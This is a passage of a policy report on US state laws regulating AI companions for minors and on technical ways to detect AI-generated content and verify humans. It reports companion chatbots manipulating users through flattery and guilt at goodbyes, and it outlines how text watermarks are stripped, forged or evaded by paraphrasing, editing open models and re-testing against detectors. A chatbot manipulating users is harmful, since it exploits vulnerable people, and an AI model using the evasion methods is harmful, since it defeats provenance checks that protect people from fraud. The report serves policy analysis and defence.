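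Other lawmakers have proposed more frequent reminders. The GUARD Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require one every 30 minutes and ban AI companions for minors. Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act would instead let minors use companions with a parent's consent. Neither has become law, and ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) described Congress in late October as doing little to regulate AI. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 calling for human-like AI services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

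### What a companion may say to a child

New York's second law regulates the content of conversations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that a company may not provide to minors or to anyone whose age it has not checked. Some are plainly dangerous, such as promoting self-harm or producing sexual content. Others, including simulated feelings, flattery and personal opinions, are normal for AI companions.

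A 14-year-old in New York might tell her AI companion that she is home from school and get this reply: "I missed you! You're the funniest person I know. Are you still sad about your parents' fight last week? I think you should forgive your dad. Let's keep this between us." The table compares how New York's act and Adam's Law would probably treat each sentence of the reply.

| Sentence | New York | California, from July 2027 |
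|---|---|---|
| "I missed you!" | Bans it, because it suggests human emotion and implies a personal relationship | Bans it as a claim to be capable of emotion |
| "You're the funniest person I know." | Bans it as flattery | Bans it if the praise is excessive for the context |
| "Are you still sad about your parents' fight last week?" | Bans it as an unprompted question about feelings, and because it uses personal information from an earlier session | Allows it only if a parent has switched memory on |
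| "I think you should forgive your dad." | Bans it as a personal opinion | Has no rule against it |
| "Let's keep this between us." | Bans it as encouraging secrecy | Probably bans it as encouraging her to conceal her use |

The reply has seven of New York's twelve features. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the act does not define a violation. If the whole reply is one violation, the maximum is $25,000. If each feature counts separately, it is seven times as much:

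7 × $25,000 = $175,000

A lawful answer would be "Hi. What would you like to talk about?" Many teenagers would find that dull, which is partly the aim of such rules. The British trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some indirect support for them, but its participants were adults, and nobody has tested New York's list.

California's standard is less strict than New York's. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the banned behaviour, whereas New York prohibits features that produce it "at any point". The difference matters because language models are unpredictable. If a chatbot flattered its user in one reply in 1,000, a teenager who received 100 replies a day would see flattery about once every ten days. The company might have complied with California's standard, but New York's act makes no explicit allowance for rare failures.

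New York's rule on memory could also backfire. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or well-being from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before, and makes no exception for safety. If a boy wrote on Monday night that he wanted to die, and on Tuesday asked how many painkillers were in a packet, the chatbot apparently could not take Monday's message into account. Adam's Law turns off most memory by default but lets a chatbot use whatever is necessary to keep the child safe. New York should add the same exception.

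Adam's Law also restricts several tactics that companies use to keep people talking. A companion must not discourage a child from taking breaks, simulate romantic interest, or present a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship. By default, it may not send push notifications, and a child may use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. New York sets no time limit, although its ban on emotional appeals would probably cover a companion that begs a child to stay.

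Companies must also assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot, and pay for independent audits from 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. This almost certainly exempts Character.AI, whose platform is being sold for about $32 million. The exemption addresses a complaint, recorded by a California State Assembly committee, that the bill would burden startups disproportionately. But as a result, the audits will mostly cover general-purpose assistants from large firms, and few of the apps that people download specifically for companionship.

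The EU has no comparable list for companions. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. It is manipulative for a companion to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, but a regulator would struggle to show that keeping someone in an app for another minute did significant harm. New York avoids that problem by banning the behaviour whether or not it hurts anyone, though this also bans some harmless behaviour.

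### Checking ages

Most of the twelve state laws protect minors only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which gives companies an incentive not to ask users' ages. California and New York remove that incentive by requiring companies either to check ages or to treat every user as a minor.

In New York, a company may offer the twelve features only to users whose age it has checked and whom it does not know to be minors. It may accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that does not require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterward, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

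The Business Council, a New York business group, opposed an earlier version of the bill in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the age checks contradicted the bill's own standard of "actual knowledge". The final act still has both, but they can work together. A company that checks nobody must switch the features off for everyone. If a company uses a proper check that wrongly identifies a 15-year-old as an adult, the company does not actually know that she is a minor, so it should not be liable.

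California will rely largely on phones and computers for age checks. Eichen and Leong explain that operating systems will collect an age when someone sets up an account, then send each app the user's age range (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). No proof of age is required, so a child who sets up her own phone can lie. On the web, where this signal may be missing, companies will probably have to use stronger methods, such as estimating age from a face or checking an identity document. A teenager could therefore face a stricter check in a browser than in an app.

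Every method makes mistakes, and most of the people it inconveniences will be adults. Character.AI has about 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million are registered to minors. Suppose that the registered ages are right, and that a check mistakes 5% of adults for minors and 10% of minors for adults:

- adults it treats as children: 18,900,000 × 0.05 = 945,000
- children it treats as adults: 2,100,000 × 0.10 = 210,000

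The 945,000 adults would have to prove their age in another way or accept the children's version. People who confide in a companion have particular reason to worry about showing an identity document, because it could connect their name to their secrets. New York's deletion rule protects them well as long as companies obey it. A promise in a privacy policy would protect them less, as Character.AI's attempt to sell its users' conversations in bankruptcy shows. Still, a company that deletes the document may already know the user's name from a payment card, so age checks mainly threaten the privacy of people who use companions for free.

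Italy has shown that a regulator can act without a special law on companions. Its data protection authority barred Replika from using people's data in February 2023, and in May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine against Luka, the company behind Replika. The authority found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had not checked ages at all when the authority first intervened. It also found that the checks Luka added later were still inadequate. The authority opened a separate investigation into how the company trains its model.

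### Duties in a crisis

All twelve state laws require companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help, such as a crisis line. Tobey and colleagues note that this is usually a condition for offering the chatbot in the state. Some laws extend the duty to eating disorders or threats of violence. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps for users who show severe or repeated signs of crisis, and Oregon's law calls for clinical expertise to guide those steps. Several states bar chatbots from posing as licensed therapists, which Kentucky accuses Character.AI's characters of doing.

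The dispute over Adam Raine's death suggests that a referral may not be enough, and Adam's Law will require more. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must not alert the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

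The company can therefore refer a child to a crisis line without telling the parents. It must notify a parent, where practicable, only after it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. There is a case for not telling parents sooner, since some teenagers would stop confiding in a chatbot that might do so, and others are in danger from their parents. But a child who ignores a crisis line may need an adult to intervene. China's 2025 draft went further and required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentioned suicide.

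### Free speech, vague terms and general assistants

Companies are likely to argue that some of these laws violate the US constitution's free-speech protections. Disclosure is the easiest requirement to defend, because American courts give states more freedom to make businesses state plain facts. Limits on what a chatbot may say are harder to justify. JCOTS, the Virginia commission, recommends that legislators regulate design features rather than content. New York's act refers to "features", but a court cannot tell whether a reply contains flattery or an opinion without considering what it means. California's time limits and notification settings apply whatever the chatbot says, so they should be safer from this objection.

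The states can reply that courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and that states have more power to restrict what children see. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites. But states were already allowed to keep pornography from minors, and that power does not cover messages such as "I missed you". A legal challenge has also delayed a 2022 Californian law on the design of online services for children, according to Built In. New York's rules on opinions and flattery therefore look more vulnerable than its rules on sexual content or self-harm.

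Vague wording makes the problem worse, since a company that cannot tell what is illegal may remove more than it has to. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a girl shows ChatGPT her second draft and it answers "Well done, this is much clearer", it may be flattering her or giving accurate feedback.

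New York's attorney general can issue rules to clarify this. One test would be whether the praise depends on the quality of the work. A researcher could submit a good essay and a poor one from otherwise identical accounts. Praising both equally would be flattery, while praising only the good one is what a teacher would do. California's ban on praise "disproportionate to the context" is already close to this test.

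The girl's example also raises the question of whether laws on companions should cover general-purpose assistants. New York's new act covers them because it applies to almost any chatbot that holds a conversation. It exempts customer service bots, research tools and similar tools only if they cannot discuss anything else. The Business Council warned that such a broad definition would effectively cut minors off from useful tools. Eichen and Leong expect Adam's Law to cover some general-purpose assistants too.

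Laws on AI companions have a strong reason to cover general assistants, because people who use AI for company mostly use those. JCOTS concludes that separating companions from other chatbots used for companionship makes little sense as policy. New York's act does not ban assistants for minors. ChatGPT could still tell a pupil that critics usually prefer the second of two poems, as long as it did not present this as its own opinion. But the act has real drawbacks. For example, a pupil with dyslexia would have to explain her needs again in every session, because the chatbot could not use what she had told it about her health.

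Most of these laws protect adults much less than minors, partly for political reasons. A White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws, except on child safety. According to JCOTS, several states focused on minors because of the order. A lonely 40-year-old may be just as susceptible as a 17-year-old to a chatbot that acts needy when he says goodbye, but New York will let a company use this tactic on him once it has checked his age.

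### Enforcement and evidence

Much of the legal action against chatbot companies relies on older laws. ABC News reports that the eight states suing OpenAI accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companions' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. Such orders collect information and do not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. A similar inquiry into social media took nearly four years to produce a report, so the companies' answers may not become public for some time.

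To test whether companies obey the new laws, researchers could open accounts in New York and in a state without such a law before 1 January 2027, send the same messages from both, and repeat the test after that date. Some accounts should belong to adults who have passed an age check and others to people who have not. De Freitas and colleagues found that 37% of popular companions' replies to a goodbye were manipulative. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%, researchers would need about 640 replies from before the law and 640 from after it.

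It will be harder to tell whether teenagers are better off. Because the laws start at different times, researchers can compare changes between states. Imagine that the share of teenagers who turn to AI before any person when they are upset falls from 20% to 14% in New York, and from 20% to 17% in similar states without such a law. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two falls:

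(20 − 14) − (20 − 17) = 3 percentage points

The comparison works only if companies treat New Yorkers differently. If they adopted New York's rules nationwide, teenagers everywhere might benefit, but the comparison would show no effect. The test accounts would reveal whether companies had done this.

Researchers should also ask teenagers which apps they use, since some may move to a foreign chatbot that ignores the rules. Otherwise, the official figures could be misleading. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could fall because fewer users were in danger, because the software missed more of those who were, or because users had switched to other apps.

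## Technical means of proving that someone online is human

A fraudster who runs a chatbot on a dating site will ignore disclosure laws, and the people who receive the chatbot's messages can barely tell them from a human's. There are two technical ways to help. AI companies can mark what their models produce so that software can recognise it later, or institutions can certify real people so that websites can be wary of everyone else. Marking works best on long texts and unaltered files, so it is less useful against romance scams, which consist mostly of short messages. Certification could make it much harder to run thousands of fake accounts, but it can't show who wrote a particular message.

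### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple version. Before the model chooses each word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word), the software takes three steps:

1. It combines the previous word with a secret rule to produce a number that looks random.
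2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into favoured words and all the rest.
3. It slightly raises the model's score for every favoured word, so the model picks those words more often.

The favoured words change at every step, so a reader notices nothing. A detector that knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the favoured words, even without access to the model. If a text has T words, g of them favoured, and γ is the share that chance would produce, the detector calculates

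z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured words, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose the rule favours half the vocabulary, so γ = 0.5:

- 130 favoured words out of 200: (130 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2
- 13 favoured words out of 20: (13 − 10) ÷ √5 ≈ 1.3

Favoured words make up 65% of both texts, but only the longer one is strong evidence. A person who didn't know the rule would use at least 130 favoured words out of 200 in fewer than one in 50,000 texts, but at least 13 out of 20 in about one in eight.

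Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text when z was above 4, which in theory means wrongly flagging 3 human texts in 100,000. This threshold caught 98.4% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens. False alarms may be more common in practice. A person who repeats a phrase containing a favoured word raises the count each time, unless the detector ignores repeats. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that the formula understates the false alarm rate, but newer work such as *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) still treats it as the standard score.

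A stronger watermark can be detected in less text. If the model could never use a word outside the favoured list, 16 tokens would be enough to reach a z-score of 4. But that rule might forbid "Obama" after "Barack", which would make the writing worse.

### Why chat messages mostly escape

Large AI companies are introducing watermarks because of the EU's AI Act. Anthropic commits in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* to marking text from all Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, wherever people use them. Bonk (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, that OpenAI plans to mark text and code generated in the EU. A fraudster outside the EU might therefore get unmarked text from ChatGPT.

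Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a model normally uses a random number to choose between two words that would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". The watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding words, without pushing the model towards particular words. A detector with the key can check whether the choices fit the calculated numbers. The watermark can't mark text where only one word is right, as after "2 + 2 =".

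This method also works poorly on short texts, and the EU's code of practice does not require marks on them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, gives the threshold as 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which is longer than most messages on a dating site.

A dating service could get around the problem by analysing all of an account's messages together. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, point out that weak signals add up across many texts if the texts are independent enough. Ten messages that each contain 13 favoured words out of 20 are weak evidence separately, but together they contain 130 out of 200, which gives the z of 4.2. However, the model would have to watermark short messages, and the service would need to read its users' messages and have a detector for each company's watermark. Each additional key it checks adds false alarms.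 In August, The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet released a detector, though the company said one would follow soon.

A watermark detector's flags, like people's suspicions of bots, are often wrong when watermarked text is rare. In an example from Phan and colleagues, one document in 1,000 carries a watermark. A detector that catches 90% of the watermarked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would be right about only 47% of the documents it flags.

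A watermark is also easy to avoid. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that someone would have to change about a quarter of a long text to remove theirs, but another AI model can paraphrase the whole text in seconds. United Nations University describes a 2025 attack that finds the words most likely to carry the signal and rewrites only those. The easiest way to avoid a watermark is to use an open model, which anyone can run on their own computer, and delete the watermarking code. Some developers build the mark into the model itself, but Phan and colleagues note that further training can weaken it.

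Finally, a watermark doesn't show that the sender is deceiving anyone. Anthropic says that its mark can't be used to tell whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. If a man in Brazil writes sincere letters in Portuguese and has Claude translate them for a woman in Poland, a detector could flag his letters just as it would flag a chatbot's messages.

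### Signed records for pictures and sound

Companies can attach a signed record of a file's origin, called a provenance record, to images, audio and video. The software that creates the file calculates a short digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and if someone has altered the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. Anthropic uses the main standard, C2PA, for images that Claude produces, and camera makers use it to record where a photo came from.

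A valid record from a camera is good evidence that a camera took the picture. It doesn't show that the person in the picture is the one sending it, and a camera can photograph a screen. Most genuine photos have no record, so the recipient can infer very little from a missing one. A scammer can remove an AI company's record by taking a screenshot, and an ordinary phone call transmits only sound, so it wouldn't carry a record attached to a cloned voice.

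Hidden watermarks in the picture or sound itself are harder to strip, but they can be forged. In a study of text for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) found that watermarks that survive editing are vulnerable to forgery, while unforgeable ones are easy to remove. Someone could change a few words of a watermarked text to turn it into a threat, and the mark would still point to the company whose model wrote the harmless original. Combining watermarks with signed records helps, but an attacker can delete the record and then edit the text. A companion study from the European Commission (2026) describes signatures and watermarks for images and video, and lists privacy and cost among the trade-offs.

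Puccetti also found that no method works across companies unless they agree on one. He suggests a central checking service that would look for a signed record and, if it found none, send the text to each participating company's detector. Users would not have to guess which model to test for, but the service couldn't help with models whose developers don't take part.

### Detectors that need no mark

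Other software looks for features typical of AI output, such as phrases that AI models use often or odd textures in video. It works without the AI company's cooperation, but its error rates vary widely.

Early detectors of AI-written text were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. It withdrew the tool six months later. That year Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. The best detectors are now much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that one commercial product, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. But they did not test it on dating messages, and newer models may write differently. A fraudster can also run a message through a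 detector before sending it and rewrite it until it passes.

Detectors of fake images, audio and video have been less accurate outside the laboratory. In 2025 Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. The detectors' scores on a standard measure of accuracy were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in earlier laboratory tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts.

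### How a personhood credential works

A website could ask people to prove that they are human instead of trying to recognise machines. Many sites already ask for a phone number, a selfie or the solution to a visual puzzle, but AI can solve the puzzles and fake the selfie, and one person can get many phone numbers. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital token that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. The token relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, and AI could do neither when the paper was written.

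Suppose a government offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. A woman enrols once, the office checks that she has not already received one, and her phone stores a secret number. When she joins a dating site, her phone does two things. It produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that her secret belongs to a valid credential, without revealing the secret or her name. In a typical design, it also puts the secret and the site's name through a one-way calculation to produce a pseudonym:

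pseudonym = f(secret, name of the site)

If a user tries to open a second account on the same site, the result will be the same, so the site can refuse. On a political forum the result will be different, and the two sites can't tell that they share a user, even if they compare records with each other and with the tax office.

Adler and colleagues want several organisations to issue credentials, each giving at most one to a person. A single issuer would limit fake accounts most strictly but would have too much power. Several issuers give people a choice, at the price of a few extra accounts each. If a dating site accepts credentials from five issuers and allows one account per credential, somebody who wants 1,000 fake profiles needs the credentials of at least 200 people:

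1,000 ÷ 5 = 200

Today he might need only 1,000 email addresses.

### World ID and government wallets

The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to check that they are human and have not enrolled before. The project had about 6 million sign-ups by July 2024, according to Adler and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Microsoft. Their paper does not endorse World ID or assess whether it meets their requirements.

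World ID is now moving into dating and video calls. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that the project announced a deal with Tinder in April 2026 and opened its Zoom service to business customers in October. On Zoom, the software compares a participant's image from the Orb with a new selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge beside the participant. World is also selling tools to banks. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, says these tools can verify AI agents as well as people.

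The Zoom badge lasts for 24 hours after one check, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. On the thirtieth day, the badge shows only that the right person passed a check a month earlier. Someone who has taken over the account since then might be able to appear with it, so a company worried about deepfakes should keep the period short.

Governments are building digital wallets, phone apps that store official documents. A 2024 EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026, but using it is voluntary. Holders can prove one fact, such as being over 18, without showing the whole document, and the law also provides for pseudonyms. A wallet could therefore serve as the basis for a personhood credential, but only if services cannot link a person's visits. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the planned design would not prevent such linking. In Canada, British Columbia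 already issues a credential similar to the one Adler and colleagues propose.

### Verified people can still deceive

A credential can't show that its holder typed a message. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could open a single verified dating account and let an AI use it to deceive people. They argue that one profile does less damage than hundreds, and that the site can permanently ban the holder. A site could also look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours.

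This works well against spam and fake reviews, which depend on large numbers of accounts. It works less well against romance fraud, where one profile can talk to many victims and a single victim can lose their savings. Real people also run most of these scams, and they could get credentials of their own. A scam compound that holds 200 trafficked workers could make them enrol, which would be enough for the 1,000 profiles in the example above. A credential also wouldn't stop real people from letting AI write their dating messages.

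### Lending, exclusion, surveillance and power

People may lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a credential works without limits, just as low-wage workers already solve visual puzzles for bots for a fraction of a cent. They propose limiting how often a credential works on each site and requiring holders to prove regularly that they still have it. If a site banned a credential, its holder would also lose access to that site. This would deter people who want to use the site, but would do little to deter someone who needs the money and has no interest in the site.

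Some people would have no credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and older people may find the process difficult. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials optional and using them only for extra features, and they point out that a well-designed credential could be easier to get than existing digital identification. But an optional credential can become a requirement without anyone deciding to make it one. If most people on a dating site have a badge, those without one will look suspicious and receive few replies unless they get one too. Adler and colleagues see a similar risk for people who speak anonymously.

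Anonymity is also at risk. Cryptography can stop the issuer from tracking a credential across the internet, but it can't stop websites from tracking users through their browsers, as they already do. A dishonest site might also pretend that a credential needs renewing and ask for a photo of the user's passport. Adler and colleagues recommend standard procedures so that people can recognise such a request as a trick. They admit that users without expertise in cryptography can't easily check whether a system protects their anonymity as promised, and some will stay silent because they fear it doesn't.

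An issuer can also abuse its position. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a company could favour the websites that pay it. Adler and colleagues want independent audits, public code and several competing issuers. But competition helps only if websites accept credentials from more than one issuer, and a site may find it cheaper to support only the largest.

World's history shows that these worries are realistic. Torpey reports that Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had induced people to consent by giving them its cryptocurrency. The Philippine regulator stopped World for a similar reason, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". World now keeps the Orb's image on the user's own phone, and its product chief points to its published code.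 Both measures improve privacy, but neither answers the objection to paying people to enrol. People who give up an iris scan for a small payment may also be willing to sell the credential.

### Calling back, meeting and agreed words

Older checks are often better for verifying a single suspicious message or call. If parents get a call from what sounds like their daughter in trouble, they can hang up and ring the number they already have for her. No detector is guaranteed to catch every voice clone, but calling back works however good the clone is, because a criminal who has cloned her voice probably doesn't have her phone.

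A family can also agree on a secret word in advance, as the FBI recommended in December 2024. Asking about a shared memory also works and needs no preparation. In 2024 a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. He asked the caller which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Both methods depend on the answer staying private, so it should not be something either person has posted online or told a companion app. They also depend on people remembering to ask while they are frightened.

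None of this helps with a stranger, because there is no known number to call and no shared past to ask about. A video call is some evidence, but software can replace a face in real time. Meeting in a public place shows that the person exists and looks like the photos, but not that they wrote the messages or are honest. Refusing to send money before meeting would stop many romance scams, whether a machine or a person writes the messages. That rule would be less useful to housebound people, who may be among the most likely to look for company online.

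### Testing which measures reduce deception

A detector's accuracy in a laboratory doesn't show whether using it reduces the money people lose to fraud. A large dating service could test this by randomly assigning cities to one of four groups: badges for verified humans, software that analyzes all of an account's messages together, a warning to meet before sending money, or no change. After a year, researchers would compare users' fraud losses across the groups. They should survey a random sample of users rather than count complaints, because many victims are too ashamed to complain. They would also need to count the honest people each measure shut out or wrongly flagged.

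If 1 user in 1,000 loses money to scammers in a year, detecting a 20% fall would take about 350,000 people in each group, and more if the service assigns whole cities rather than individuals, as it would here. Researchers should check whether fraud rises in the cities without the new measures, since scammers may move there. They should also measure money lost to badge holders separately, because a badge could make matters worse if users trust a verified scammer more than an unverified one.

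Testing agreed words would need a much smaller trial. Researchers could recruit families who consent to receive a fake emergency call within the next six months, and help a random half choose a word. If 60% of the other families would agree to send money and the word reduced this to 45%, about 170 families in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. The delay matters because a word only helps if someone remembers to ask for it months later.
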